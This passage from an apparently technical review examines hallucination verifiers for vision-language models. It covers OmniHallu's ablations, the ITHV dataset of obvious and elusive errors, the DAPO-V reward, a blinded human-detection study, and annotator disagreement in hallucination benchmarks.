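The verifier may not be good at choosing which claims to send to the experts. Sending a random 34.2% of samples would recover about 34% of the four-point gap, for a score near 80.3, while the verifier's own selection scored 80.52. If the table also covers generated images, the selection looks somewhat better, but in either case the experts would have corrected many judgments that the verifier was confident about. One likely reason is that the verifier is least sure where the experts disagree, and the experts are also less reliable there.

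Removing any part of the reward lowered the verifier's macro-F1, and removing agreement with experts lowered it the most. The score fell from 78.94 to 71.55 without agreement with experts, to 74.21 without the human labels, and to 77.10 without the calibration term. The calibration term mainly affected confidence. The average gap between the verifier's confidence and its accuracy was 4 percentage points with the full reward and 15 without that term.

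The large effect of the experts' verdicts calls for caution because, if the experts share a mistake, training encourages the verifier to learn it, and majority voting can't correct it, as *OmniHallu* acknowledges. One expert, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, is a larger version of the verifier's starting model. In a check of 50 misclassified samples per task, most errors on images involved small or half-hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes.

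The experiments don't include the untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so the gain from training alone is unknown. Much of the full system's lead also comes from GPT-5.2. With GPT-4.1 instead, the system scored 78.44 on text about images, slightly below the 78.88 of UniHD, an older tool-based checker that also used GPT-4.1. An open verifier trained this way still depends on closed models to split text into claims, provide part of the training signal and handle difficult cases.

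### Looking again

A system without experts can check the image again before withholding a claim. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tests this on descriptions by LLaVA 1.5, taking one claimed object from each of 1,563 images. About 21% of the objects weren't in the images. The system gathers more visual evidence for doubtful claims, then asserts as many claims as it can while keeping the hallucination rate at or below 10% under a statistical guarantee. It could assert 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without the extra evidence. Since only about a fifth of all claims were false, at least two thirds of the claims it withheld were true.

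A verifier can also be trained for a specialized field such as medical imaging. Song (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 2B to locate findings in medical images. The verifier searches for the finding that an answer mentions and for an altered version that should be elsewhere. If an answer reports a shadow in the left lung, for instance, the altered version could place it in the right lung. When both searches lead to the same spot, the location is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Because the verifier is separate from the model that wrote the answer, it can check models whose internals are not accessible.

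### Errors that people overlook

Verifiers need labels to train on, and people miss some clearly visible hallucinations. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers pictures with short descriptions, some containing one wrong word, and gave them 15 seconds to find it. In one case, only 20% noticed that a boat described as wooden was not made of wood. The median response took 2.3 seconds, so most people barely checked.

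Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, extended this into ITHV, the Image-Text Hallucination Verifiability Dataset. It has 2,728 items on images from AMBER and RealWorldQA, a set of real-world photographs. The items call for a true-or-false judgment, a short answer, a choice among options or a correction. Five people from a pool of 65 volunteers judged each source item within 20 seconds.

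An error counts as obvious if at least four of the five people judged it correctly. It counts as elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds. ITHV has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 without a hallucination. For a picture of a boy with a goose, everyone rejected the mention of a toy gun that wasn't there, but only 40% rejected the description of the boy's pacifier as a blue candy.

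Five judges are too few to classify a single item reliably. If 60% of people would notice an error, a panel of five has about a one-in-three chance of labeling it obvious and a nearly equal or higher chance of labeling it elusive. The two groups still differ over hundreds of items, but a new panel would change many individual labels.

### DAPO-V: a larger penalty for elusive errors

Pang and colleagues used ITHV to train models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Ordinary DAPO rewards correct answers equally. Their extension, DAPO-V, makes a wrong answer cost more when people find the item hard to judge:

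$$R = C - \frac{\lambda}{p_H}\,(1-a)(1-C)$$

$C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the share of people who judged the item correctly, and $p_H$ is the share of training items for which $a$ is recorded. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio $\lambda/p_H$ starts at 0.5, so a wrong answer about the toy gun ($a = 1$) earns 0, one about the candy ($a = 0.4$) earns −0.3 and one about the boat ($a = 0.2$) earns −0.4.

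During training, DAPO-V estimates the average of $(1-a)$ times the model's error rate. It raises $\lambda$ when this average exceeds a fixed budget and lowers $\lambda$ when it doesn't. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would turn rewards of 1 and −0.4 into the same training signal as 1 and 0.

DAPO-V checks responses against reference answers that people reviewed beforehand. An exact match passes automatically. Otherwise, the open model Qwen3.5 9B compares the response with the reference and the image. DAPO-V therefore provides evidence about which errors to penalize, but not about whether an open verifier can find them without a reference.

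The table gives accuracy on ITHV's test items.

| Model | Training | Obvious (%) | Elusive (%) | All items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | none | 50.5 | 27.9 | 57.5 |
| | DAPO | 76.6 | 44.5 | 70.0 |
| | DAPO-V | 77.7 | 54.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | none | 66.0 | 37.9 | 66.9 |
| | DAPO | 82.6 | 58.9 | 77.8 |
| | DAPO-V | 82.9 | 64.7 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | none | 53.4 | 32.7 | 60.7 |
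| | DAPO | 80.6 | 56.8 | 77.3 |
| | DAPO-V | 82.0 | 65.1 | 79.0 |

Most of the improvement on elusive items came from ordinary training on correct answers. For LLaVA-OneVision, this training (DAPO) added 24 points, and the penalties in DAPO-V added another eight. The 715 elusive items had to cover training, validation and testing. If a fifth of them were used for testing, eight points would be about a dozen questions. The extra gain is probably real, though, because it appeared in all three models and similar penalties added four to five points with PPO and GRPO.

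The penalty itself sometimes matters more than the adaptive budget. With a constant penalty, LLaVA-OneVision reached 63.8% on elusive items, close to DAPO-V's 65.1%, though the constant penalty helped Qwen2.5-VL 7B much less. On ordinary COCO captions, DAPO-V hardly differed from DAPO. LLaVA-OneVision's CHAIR rate was 29.6% before training, 28.8% after DAPO and 28.2% after DAPO-V.

### The blinded study

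Pang and colleagues also tested whether training changes how easily people notice the errors that remain. LLaVA-OneVision described the same images before training, after DAPO and after DAPO-V. The researchers picked 100 sentences that contained a hallucination from each version. Ten participants then judged whether each sentence fitted its image, without knowing which version it came from.

| Version | Hallucinations noticed (%) | Average time (seconds) |
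|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.0 | 12.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 13.2 |
| DAPO-V | 77.2 | 11.8 |

With 100 sentences per version, the 17-point gap between DAPO and DAPO-V is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten-point drop from the untrained model to DAPO could be. That drop is the main evidence for the idea in the paper's title that training for accuracy makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

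The prompt told the model to describe each image "boldly" and to make inferences about unclear details, which produces more guesses than normal use would. The study could include only errors that the researchers noticed, so the hardest errors to see are probably missing. Since every version contributed 100 errors, the detection rates don't show how many errors each version makes.

### What this means for verifiers

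When annotators misjudge claims, they also make the labels used to assess verifiers less reliable. Suppose a set of answers contains 20 false claims and the annotators overlook five of them. A verifier that rejects all 20 appears to raise five false alarms, while one that rejects only the 15 they caught gets a perfect score. Training the first verifier on those labels would make it worse by teaching it to accept the other five.

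The 20-second limit exaggerates the problem, since annotators who build a benchmark usually have more time, but they still disagree a great deal. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked hallucinations in 18,400 model answers and 1,600 answers that people wrote with deliberate mistakes. They agreed most on the deliberate mistakes and least on randomly chosen model answers, which are what a verifier has to judge in practice.

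Ehsan and colleagues entered the competition that used these annotations. They found that 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated had been marked by only one of the three annotators. The annotators disagreed partly about where an error begins and ends. In other cases, an annotator marked a statement that was correct but hard to confirm from the picture, such as the name of a place.

OmniHallu's benchmark excludes the roughly 24% of samples on which its three annotators did not fully agree. Its accuracy figures therefore apply to clearer claims than a verifier would check in practice. The filter also doesn't remove false claims that all three annotators accepted.

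Some indirect evidence suggests that models and people struggle with the same claims. Before training, the three models in the ITHV experiments were right on 50 to 66% of the obvious items but only 28 to 38% of the elusive ones. OmniHallu's verifier started from one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In an example from Pang, Cheng and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision accepted a description of a knit cap as a black beret, an error that people also tended to miss.

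Ehsan and colleagues found a related pattern with five open models. Characters flagged by more models tended to be marked by more annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for characters and 0.51 for whole answers. Some of this agreement comes from training, because four of the five models had learned from annotations in the same dataset. Even so, the published counts imply that about 45% of the annotators' marks fell on characters that none of the models flagged.

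None of these experiments tests whether a trained claim verifier accepts the same false claims as people. ITHV's items require answers and corrections as well as verdicts, and its models were not trained verifiers. Running OmniHallu's verifier on ITHV's true-or-false items, whose labels were reviewed separately, would test this directly. If the verifier accepted elusive errors much more often than obvious ones, human reviewers would be a poor safeguard against its mistakes.
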